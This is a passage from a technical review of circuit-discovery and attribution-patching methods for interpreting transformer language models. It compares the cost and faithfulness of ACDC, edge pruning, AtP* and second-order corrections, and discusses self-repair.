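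The threshold has a larger effect. On a small model that completes Python documentation, with 1,377 edges, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges and a KL divergence of 0.33. A threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2. On the IOI task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a tidy circuit of nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the published circuit, but it contained no negative name movers. These appeared when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398 and kept 443 edges, along with several heads that are not in the published circuit. (The nine-head search also treated each head's three inputs as one, so the threshold was not the only difference.)

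A low threshold does not guarantee a faithful circuit either, because it limits how much each removal increases the KL divergence, but these increases add up. With 32,480 removals at a threshold of 0.00398, the total could in principle reach 129, compared with about 0.69 for a coin toss between the two names in an IOI sentence. Real searches stay far below this limit, but the user has to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

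Replacing the KL divergence with the task's own metric causes another problem. A search that maximizes the logit difference can remove components that work against the correct answer, which makes the circuit better at the task than the full model. Some circuits for the IOI task reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

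Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each component. Syed and colleagues credit the idea to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Let *m*(*a*) be the metric on the clean prompt as a function of one component's activation *a*, with everything after that component computed normally. Activation patching measures *m*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>) − *m*(*a*<sub>clean</sub>) by actually making the replacement. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

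*m*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>) = *m*(*a*<sub>clean</sub>) + (*a*<sub>corr</sub> − *a*<sub>clean</sub>) · ∇*m*(*a*<sub>clean</sub>) + higher-order terms

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the attribution score:

*m*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>) − *m*(*a*<sub>clean</sub>) ≈ (*a*<sub>corr</sub> − *a*<sub>clean</sub>) · ∇*m*(*a*<sub>clean</sub>)

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1) on the corrupted one, and the metric's gradient with respect to that output is (0.8, −0.3). The score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.3) = −1.2, so patching this head should lower the metric by about 1.2. A negative score here means the head supports the behaviour. The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between the two activations, but it can be badly wrong if it doesn't.

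The method needs less compute because a backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model at once, as it does in training. Each pair of prompts therefore needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, however many components the model has.

| Task on GPT-2 small, for one pair of prompts | Patched forward passes | With attribution patching |
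|---|---|---|
| Score all heads and MLP layers | 156 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Score all heads at each of 14 token positions | 2,016 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Score all edges | 32,923 | 2 forward, 1 backward |

Counting the backward pass as two forward passes, attribution patching needs about 8,000 times less computation than patching for the edges.

### Scores for edges

The last row of the table is possible because of a shortcut used by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Because a component's input is a sum, a small change in any one term has the same effect as an equal change in the total, so all the edges into an input share one gradient. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

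(*u*<sub>corr</sub> − *u*<sub>clean</sub>) · (gradient of the metric at *v*'s input)

The ordinary backward pass computes these gradients. Edge attribution patching averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score, and keeps the top *k*. The user still has to choose *k*, but the order in which the program processes the edges no longer affects the result.

The number of passes stays constant as the model grows, but the work of combining the results does not. Each edge needs its own vector multiplication. For CodeLlama-13B, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, this comes to about 20 billion multiplications per token, which is more than in a forward pass of the model. That is still negligible next to millions of forward passes. (Syed and colleagues write that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of components. With one test per edge, it grows only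 quadratically.)

Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC took 5.2 hours on 200 sentences, while edge attribution patching took 21 seconds on the same sentences. Patching every edge exactly is so slow that Syed and colleagues left it out of their comparisons on GPT-2 small and ran it only on a smaller model.

The method does not test the circuit during the search. It scores each edge with the rest of the network intact, so it can miss both members of an interchangeable pair. On the tiny transformer with two interchangeable heads, a closely related gradient score missed both, whereas ACDC found one.

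Edge attribution patching also restricts the choice of metric. The KL divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task metrics such as the logit difference. They recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination recovered the Python documentation circuit better than attribution alone.

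### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets an adjustable number *z* between 0 and 1. The input to component *i* becomes

Σ<sub>j</sub> [*z*<sub>ji</sub> *y*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *z*<sub>ji</sub>) *ỹ*<sub>j</sub>]

where *y*<sub>j</sub> is the output of an earlier component *j* on the clean prompt and *ỹ*<sub>j</sub> is its output on the corrupted one. A *z* of 1 keeps the edge, a *z* of 0 replaces it with the corrupted value, and anything in between mixes the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while a penalty pushes more and more of them towards 0. Because the edges change together, the search can take account of how they interact. At the end, the program rounds every value to 0 or 1.

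Searching with edge masks alone had trouble reaching small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks that switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once, so the search could discard unimportant components quickly.

On GPT-2 small, training took 3,000 steps with 32 examples per step. Each example needs a corrupted run, a normal run to provide the target, a masked run and a backward pass, for a total of about 288,000 forward passes and 96,000 backward passes. ACDC needs up to 6.6 million forward passes to test every edge on 200 sentences. Unlike the number of passes ACDC needs, the number of training steps does not automatically rise with the number of edges.

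Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the IOI task, with each one removing about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 400 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | Not run | 0.92 |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s | 3.47 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s | 0.25 |

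ACDC's circuit was less faithful than picking between the names at random, and attribution's was much worse. More data slightly lowered edge pruning's divergence, to 0.20, but did not help attribution.

Edge pruning's time barely changes with dataset size because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, so with 200 examples it processes each one hundreds of times. With 100,000 examples, the largest dataset, it appears four times as fast as edge attribution patching, even though it needs more passes per example. The difference probably comes from the software rather than the methods.

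Bhaskar and colleagues also applied edge pruning to a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". They searched for one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three solved examples. The first circuit had 1,041 edges and an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The second had 1,464 edges and an accuracy of 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

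Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours. A typical search on GPT-2 small took 45 minutes on one GPU. GPU time therefore rose about 1,500-fold for a model roughly 100 times as large, though the larger search also used twice as many training steps. After finding the edges, Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small part of one circuit, where two heads seemed to combine an operator with the values on either side of it. They left this as an untested hypothesis.

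The circuit that edge pruning finds depends on the random starting point, though not on the order of the edges. Across 12 starts on GPT-2 small, the circuits were about equally faithful, but two circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined set of edges.

### Fast filters before slow searches

If a fast method can safely discard most of a network, a slower one has less left to search. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) used edge attribution patching as the filter and edge pruning as the main search. They set the filter to keep many edges and used the attribution scores to initialize the pruning masks.

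On GPT-2 small and the IOI task, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for edge pruning alone. Its KL divergence was practically the same (0.188 against 0.190), and its accuracy was slightly lower (75.9% against 77.2%). The generous filter matters because the S-inhibition heads get low individual scores. Attribution patching dropped some of them when used alone to produce the final circuit, but the hybrid kept all four.

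Gu and colleagues tested one task on one small model, which is too little evidence for their claim to challenge the idea that speed and faithfulness fundamentally conflict. The attribution stage took only about 4 seconds, so edge pruning still accounts for nearly all the remaining runtime, and cutting the total by just under half would not change which models are feasible to analyze. The attribution stage can also discard edges that edge pruning would have kept, and edge pruning cannot restore them.

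*APP* ("accelerated path patching"; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) applies a different filter before path patching. Automated path patching works backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues did by hand. Every head that passes a test becomes a new receiver and sets off another round of tests, so the computation required depends on the number of receivers multiplied by the number of possible senders.

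Their filter adapts FLAP, a method for making models smaller by removing heads with low importance. Ordinary FLAP judges importance from a head's weights and activations, and it tends to remove heads that matter only for a particular task. The adapted version multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between the activations on clean and corrupted prompts:

score = |*W*| × ‖*X*<sub>clean</sub> − *X*<sub>corr</sub>‖

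A head that responds the same way to both prompts gets a score near zero. Some of these heads are still necessary for the task, so Andersen and colleagues kept every head that either version selected. This removed 56% of the heads on average.

The tests covered four models, up to Qwen2.5-7B with about 7 billion parameters, on five tasks. The reported speed-up of 59.63% to 93.27% means dividing the computation by about 2.5 to 15. Removing about half the heads can reduce computation this much because it leaves fewer senders and fewer receivers. If 44% of each remain, about 19% of the sender-receiver pairs are left, a fivefold reduction.

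The circuits from the accelerated search preserved 70.42% of the full model's logit difference on average, compared with 76.00% for ordinary path patching. (The individual results reported for path patching average about 74.6%, so the gap may be somewhat smaller.) Some individual losses were much larger. On the IOI task in GPT-2 large, performance fell from 92.60% to 68.33%, and the accelerated search found fewer than half of the heads in the original circuit. Both searches also ignored the MLP layers, which contribute heavily to tasks such as recalling facts.

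### Memory

Memory can limit a search long before time does. An ordinary forward pass keeps only the running sum in the residual stream, one vector per token position. An edge search has to change what one component receives from another without changing what other components receive, so it needs each term of the sum separately. For edge pruning on CodeLlama-13B, this means over 1,600 vectors per position instead of one, plus the same number from the corrupted run. Training also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. Bhaskar and colleagues divided the model among the GPUs and recomputed some activations to save memory, but each search still used 600 gigabytes of system memory in addition to the GPUs' memory.

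Smaller models can hit the same limit on cheaper hardware. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reports that Llama3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, does not fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU once the edge search is switched on. Some models that do fit can process only one or two examples at a time.

The number of edge masks in that study's original method grows roughly as *H*²*B*² for a model with *B* layers of *H* heads, so doubling both multiplies it by 16. The paper then lets a head's inputs receive separate edges from only a limited number of layers. This reduces the growth to about *H*²*B* + *HB*², so the same doubling multiplies the number by 8. Accuracy suffered little, but the same restriction did not work for the inputs of the MLP layers. The reduction depends on the assumption that individual long-range edges between heads are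 unimportant, which a circuit search would normally be expected to test.

### The cost of good prompts

All these methods need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which somebody has to write. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each activation has a counterpart at the same position. In a task about gendered pronouns, Andersen and colleagues compare "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "That person is such a good friend, isn't". "So" is there only because "That person" is one token longer than "Emily".

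Prompts that work for one model may need changes for another. GPT-2 treats a two-digit year ending such as "73" as a single token, but Qwen2.5 splits it into two digits. Andersen and colleagues therefore had to redefine the metric for the Greater-Than task to use it on both models.

A poorly chosen corrupted prompt can hide components from an automated search, as it can from a single patch. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a compiled transformer that reverses lists, some components responded only to token positions, which were the same in the original and corrupted prompts. The researchers had to scramble the position information in the corrupted run for ACDC to detect these components. On the compiled models, ACDC recovered the known circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs.

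*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, rates circuit discovery as highly resource-intensive and identifies its main limitation as sensitivity to the setup and the contrasting inputs. Even with faster algorithms, each new behaviour needs its own dataset, and researchers still rely largely on judgement to check that the prompts in each pair differ only in the intended detail.

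### Claims for models of 70 billion parameters

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) presents a method that searches in stages and reports circuits for modular arithmetic. Its run times range from 180 seconds on GPT-2 small to 28,400 seconds (nearly eight hours) on Llama-70B, the largest model in the comparison. ACDC ran out of memory on the much smaller Pythia-1.4B.

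If these figures hold up, they are a large advance on the 35 hours and 32 GPUs that edge pruning needed for a model less than a fifth the size. But the circuits preserved 97% of the behaviour on GPT-2 small and only 82% on Llama-70B, while the number of edges rose from 341 to 8,923. The preprint also lists an "exhaustive" search of GPT-2 small that took four hours. That search cannot have tested every possible circuit, which would take vastly longer, so it is unclear what standard the faster method is supposed to match. Modular arithmetic is also an unusually regular task, so success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on behaviours that are harder to define.

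The table compares the methods on the evidence from these studies.

| Method | Cost as the network grows | Largest model tested | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to one forward pass per edge, so roughly the square of the number of heads | GPT-2 medium | Independence from order and threshold; one of two interchangeable components |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass, plus a vector multiplication per edge | GPT-2 small | Exact scores; interactions between edges |
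| Edge pruning | A chosen number of training steps, each slower and needing more memory on a larger model | CodeLlama-13B | Low memory use; the same circuit from every random start |
| Hybrid of attribution and pruning | As for edge pruning, with 46% less time in its one test | GPT-2 small | Any edge that the filter wrongly discards |
| Accelerated path patching | Receivers multiplied by senders, after a filter that removes about 56% of heads | Qwen2.5-7B | MLP layers; some heads and some performance |
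| Hierarchical decomposition | From 3 minutes on GPT-2 small to nearly 8 hours on the largest model | Llama-70B | A growing share of the behaviour |

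## Attribution scores checked against exact interventions

Gradient-based scores take the least compute of any way to rank the parts of a language model, and a researcher can check any single score by running the patch whose effect it estimates. Let Δ be the measured effect of patching one component and Δ̂ that component's attribution score. The score's error is Δ − Δ̂.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared attribution scores with exact interventions on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Scores that are far too low do more harm than scores that are too high, because researchers can patch the top-scoring components exactly and find the overestimates, but they don't go back to check the low-scoring ones. Checking every component is rarely possible. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each one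 would need its own forward pass.

### Saturation

Attribution patching fails most clearly where a function is nearly flat. The sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−x</sup>), for example, rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid of an activation that is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 0.99995 to 0.5, a change of −0.49995. The slope at 10 is only 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a change of −10 × 0.000045 = −0.00045. This is about 1,100 times too small, so the component would look irrelevant.

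Integrated gradients, an older method for finding which inputs matter to a network, averages the slope along the path between the two values. At 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, the slopes are 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966, and their average is 0.0499. Multiplying this by −10 gives −0.499, which is almost exactly right. With more points, the estimate approaches the true change, because the integral of a slope is the total change.

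Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the clean prompt, *z*, with those of the corrupted prompt, *z*′, and run the model on each blend. The score of an edge from component *u* to component *v* is

(*z*′<sub>u</sub> − *z*<sub>u</sub>) · (1/*m*) Σ<sub>k</sub> ∇<sub>v</sub>*L*(*z*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z*′))

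where *L* is the negative of the metric, ∇<sub>v</sub> is the gradient at *v*'s input, and *k* runs from 1 to *m*. Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, so the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. Each blend gives gradients for all the edges at once, and the method takes in theory five times as long as the plain version. It also works with the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not on the blends.

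EAP-IG blends the prompts, which changes every component at once, so the gradient for one edge comes from a network in which everything else has partly changed too. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this measures something different from the effect of patching one edge alone. A stricter version changes one head at a time and leaves the rest of the network clean. It converges to the exact effect, but with ten points per head it needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so the stricter version saves no compute.

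### Saturated attention

The softmax in an attention head saturates in the same way. The head scores how well a *query* vector from the current position matches a *key* vector from each position it can attend to, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. When only one key varies, its weight is a sigmoid function of its score. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token is on the flat part of the curve.

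Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B. Their clean prompt gave the city Barcelona and asked for its country, and their corrupted prompt did the same for Beijing. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, and patching them greatly changed the attention weights.

Their remedy is to compute the softmax step exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it:

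Δ̂ = Σ<sub>k</sub> (patched weight on position *k* − clean weight on position *k*) × ∂*m*/∂(weight on position *k*)

In the sigmoid example, the weight falls by 0.49995, and the correction multiplies this correct figure by the slope of the metric with respect to the weight. Doing this separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that the time grows only with the square, and correcting for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On the city prompts, the correction accounted for most of the improvement in finding attention components.

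### Effects that cancel

A component can change the logits directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. If the two effects have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a small error in estimating one can be large relative to the total.

Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, so patching it changes the metric by 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total effect is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, one hundredth of the true value.

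GradDrop, the second correction of Kramár and colleagues, deliberately disturbs this balance. It runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a ten-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 1.00. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.001. The combined score is 1.008/9 = 0.112. It is close to the true 0.10 only by coincidence, but it ranks the neuron high enough for someone to check it.

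GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that it recovered on the city prompts. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs.

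Kramár and colleagues call the combination of the two corrections AtP\*. Even without the corrections, finding and verifying the components with the largest effects took fewer forward passes with attribution patching than with any other shortcut they tried. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments. AtP\* still missed a small minority of components.

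### A bound on missed components

After verifying the top 1,024 components, a researcher may want to know how large an effect any of the others could have. Kramár and colleagues estimate this by patching random subsets of components. For each component, they compare the average result of the runs that patched it with the average of the runs that did not. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's effect.

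A statistical test then determines whether the data rule out an effect of size *θ* or more. The smallest *θ* that the test rules out for every unverified component is an upper bound on the size of any effect the scores have missed, at a confidence level the researcher chooses. More runs tighten the bound. For averages over many prompt pairs, finding the bound takes much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

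The bound depends on the assumptions that effects add up and that measurements are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found the second assumption mostly true on inspection. The first fails for components that back each other up. In the max(*a*, *b*) network, removing *a* matters only in runs that also remove *b*. If each run patches 1% of components, those runs are rare, so the estimated effect of *a* is close to zero.

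### Other rules for the backward pass

Some methods keep the single backward pass but change what it computes. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces gradients with propagation coefficients, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). One simple coefficient is a neuron's output divided by its input. For example, GELU, a common activation function that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, has an output of −0.045 and a slope of −0.085 at an input of −2. Patching the input to 0 raises the output by 0.045, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17. The ratio of output to input is 0.0227, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the correct 0.045.

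The ratio is exact here only because the patched value is 0. For a patch from −2 to 1, the true change is 0.887, but the ratio gives 0.068. A different rule can remove a systematic error for one kind of patch without being accurate for others. Neither of the two 2026 studies compared relevance patching with exact effects. Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their main comparison because it scores units of a different size.

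GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through softmax and normalisation layers. It addresses the way softmax redistributes attention when a score changes. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens. Two have a score of 5 and a value of 1, and the third has a score of 0 and a value of 0. The head outputs 0.997. If a patch lowers the first token's score to 0, its attention moves to the second token, and the output falls only to 0.993. If a patch lowers both scores to 0, the output falls to 0.667, a drop fifty times the sum of the drops from patching each score separately.

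The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, so it gives both tokens a score near zero. Zhang and Wang say that GIM removes the compensating part of the gradient. They also compared its scores with exact patching of single heads, with mixed results. In one test on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five most important heads, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Poor results on this measure are not surprising, because when attention moves from one token to another, the exact effect of patching one of them really is small, and a method built to ignore the compensation will give a different score.

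### A second-order correction

The attribution score is the first term of a Taylor expansion, so adding the second term is an obvious way to improve it. For a patch that changes an activation by *δ*,

Δ = ∇*m* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The full matrix would be enormous, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product *Hδ*, which a program can compute by running a second backward pass through the first one. Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

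They also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

*R* = |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2|Δ̂|)

When *R* is close to 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

A second derivative helps little on the flat part of a curve, where it is also nearly zero. In the sigmoid example, the correction changes the estimate from −0.00045 to −0.0027, but the exact effect is −0.49995. The reliability score *R* is 5 here, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. In such cases, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct at each one. Five steps give −0.451, which is less accurate than the five-point average of −0.499 and takes twice as many backward passes.

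Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
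| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

The correction worked well on most IOI and Greater-Than prompts. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task, at 0.765. Attribution patching scored it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Even without the correction, though, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads.

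Zhang and Wang also report that error fell by 72% to 90% for the typical attention head, where it was only 4% to 7% to begin with. Error fell less for the heads that matter most for a circuit, and very little for those heads on factual recall. For that task, the researchers corrupted each prompt by replacing one token with a random one, which can change activations a lot.

Some of the remaining error may come from a difference in set-up between the exact measurements and the estimates, rather than from the estimators. Integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect as points are added, when applied to one head at a time. On Pythia-410M, however, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error on the IOI task from 17.3% to 18.5%. Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients as the best achievable accuracy and do not explain the gap.

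Their central claim is that most of the error arises in the layers after a component and not in the component's own activation function. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They compared the metric's full second derivative with *f*″, the curvature of a neuron's activation function *f*, and found almost no correlation (0.04). A correction based on *f*″ alone made the estimates much worse. But by the chain rule, if *z* is the neuron's input and *a* = *f*(*z*) its output, the second derivative is

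*m*″(*a*) *f*′(*z*)² + *m*′(*a*) *f*″(*z*)

The local curvature is multiplied by *m*′(*a*), the effect of the neuron's output on the metric, and this factor varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. A comparison that omits it would show little correlation even if all the error were local.

Their own results for neurons suggest the opposite. In Pythia-410M, the typical error was 35.2% when they scored a neuron's input and 4.3% when they scored its output. Patching either one has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network. The two scores differ only in whether the gradient passes through the neuron's own activation function, so most of the 35.2% error seems to arise there. Correcting the input scores reduced their error to 11.7%, which is still higher than the 4.3% for uncorrected output scores. Kramár and colleagues already scored outputs for this reason, and doing so takes no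 extra computation.

Zhang and Wang also report a much larger improvement than AtP\* achieved on the same heads, but they had to write their own version of AtP\*, so the comparison may not be with the original method. They describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block gradients one whole layer at a time.

### What the correction costs

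An exact patch takes one forward pass. A second-order correction for a single component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, so measuring the component's effect directly takes less compute than correcting the estimate.

Zhang and Wang get around this by computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading off each component's part of it. The whole computation then takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. However, the part belonging to component *i* is

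*δ*<sub>i</sub>ᵀ*H*<sub>ii</sub>*δ*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *δ*<sub>i</sub>ᵀ*H*<sub>ij</sub>*δ*<sub>j</sub>

Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching *i* alone. The sum also contains *i*'s interactions with every other component, which can be large. The error bounds therefore describe a different correction from the low-compute version, one that takes more compute than exact patching.

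In the later study by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took about as long as 15 exact patches. This ratio is partly due to the software, which ran the exact patches in batches of 16 but the products one at a time.

### Correction from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues use exact patches to learn about the errors in other components' scores. Their method, Guided-AP, works because the errors on one prompt often lean the same way. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in about half of the cases. With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, the procedure is as follows:

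1. Score every neuron in the layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores and divide them into eight equal groups. Patch eight neurons from each group, 64 in total, and record the error of each score.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to the score of every neuron that has no exact measurement.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores, and replace those scores with the measured effects.

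The sample in step 2 has to represent ordinary neurons. When the researchers instead took the median error of the 256 highest-scoring neurons, the estimates got worse in eight of nine tests.

Tests of Guided-AP covered three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using the IOI task, factual recall and subject-verb agreement. The comparison method used the same running time to patch the highest-scoring neurons exactly and left the other scores unchanged. Guided-AP's average error was lower than the comparison method's by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-32B, Guided-AP measured only 1% of the neurons in each layer.

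The table compares several methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. The times are for the IOI task.

| Method | Error, IOI | Error, factual recall | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the highest scores | 1.29% | 1.73% | 2.61 |
| AtP\* followed by exact patches | 1.29% | 1.72% | 3.46 |
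| Second-order correction, one step | 1.32% | 1.76% | 18.69 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 1.31% | 1.76% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0 | 0 | 125.24 |

The second-order methods and integrated gradients corrected only 256 neurons per layer, so they could hardly do better than measuring those neurons exactly. Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly.

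Guided-AP improves on plain attribution patching only slightly in absolute terms, because plain attribution patching was already within 2% on this measure. Both Guided-AP and the comparison method found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction is more useful for estimating the many small effects than for deciding which neurons belong in a circuit. Part of the gain seems to come from fitting rounding errors in the exact measurements. When the researchers recalculated the reference values with more precise arithmetic at the model's output, the advantage on Gemma's IOI task fell from 17% to 10%.

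The much larger errors in Zhang and Wang's table are compatible with these figures. The table covers the five most important attention heads and uses different patches and a different denominator, whereas the later study adds up errors over all the neurons in a layer. An error rate for attribution patching is hard to interpret unless the type of component and the error measure are given.

### Errors that recur across prompts

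Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each component's error from earlier prompts of the same task. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts and used them to correct the average effects of attention heads on 100 new prompts.

On factual recall, the correction removed 75% of the error in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without running any exact patches on the new prompts. On the IOI task, it made no clear difference in Qwen3-8B and raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. On subject-verb agreement, the improvement was too uncertain to establish. A possible reason for the failure is that the calibration measured heads mainly on prompts where their scores were large, and their errors on other prompts may have been different.

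The calibration also takes time. Where the correction helped, the researchers project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much time as the calibration used. A circuit study that uses a few hundred prompts would do better to spend that time on exact patches.

### When every single effect is exact

Exact patching removes the estimator's error, but each measurement still gives only the effect of patching one component with the rest of the network intact. Patching components *i* and *j* together adds an interaction effect that neither individual measurement includes. To second order, this effect is *δ*<sub>i</sub>ᵀ*H*<sub>ij</sub>*δ*<sub>j</sub>.

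Zhang and colleagues measured the size of these interaction terms for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the IOI task. For each head, they divided the combined size of its interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. Much of the increase comes from adding up more terms, but a ratio of 77.2 over 1,151 other heads still corresponds to a typical interaction about 2.3 times the head's own curvature, or about 4.6 times its second-order term, which is half the curvature. A method that makes each head's individual score exact therefore still leaves out effects at least as large as many of those it corrects.

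Zhang and Wang argue that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure all the interactions grows as the square of the number of components. But one product along a component's patch gives its interactions with all the others, so one product per component is enough. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. However, these products measure only pairwise interactions under small changes, and the redundancy that causes the most trouble for circuit discovery often appears only when a patch is large.

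The 5% drop from disabling GPT-2 small's name mover heads is measured correctly, but it greatly understates what they normally contribute, because backup heads take over, an effect called self-repair.

Self-repair can occur without dedicated backup heads because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, roughly by dividing it by its overall size. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the direction of the correct answer, and unrelated components contribute 1 in a perpendicular direction. After rescaling, the answer's strength is 2/√5 = 0.89. Removing one head halves the signal before rescaling, but the rescaled strength falls only to 1/√2 = 0.71, a drop of 21%. Redistributed attention, as in the three-token example, compensates in a similar way.

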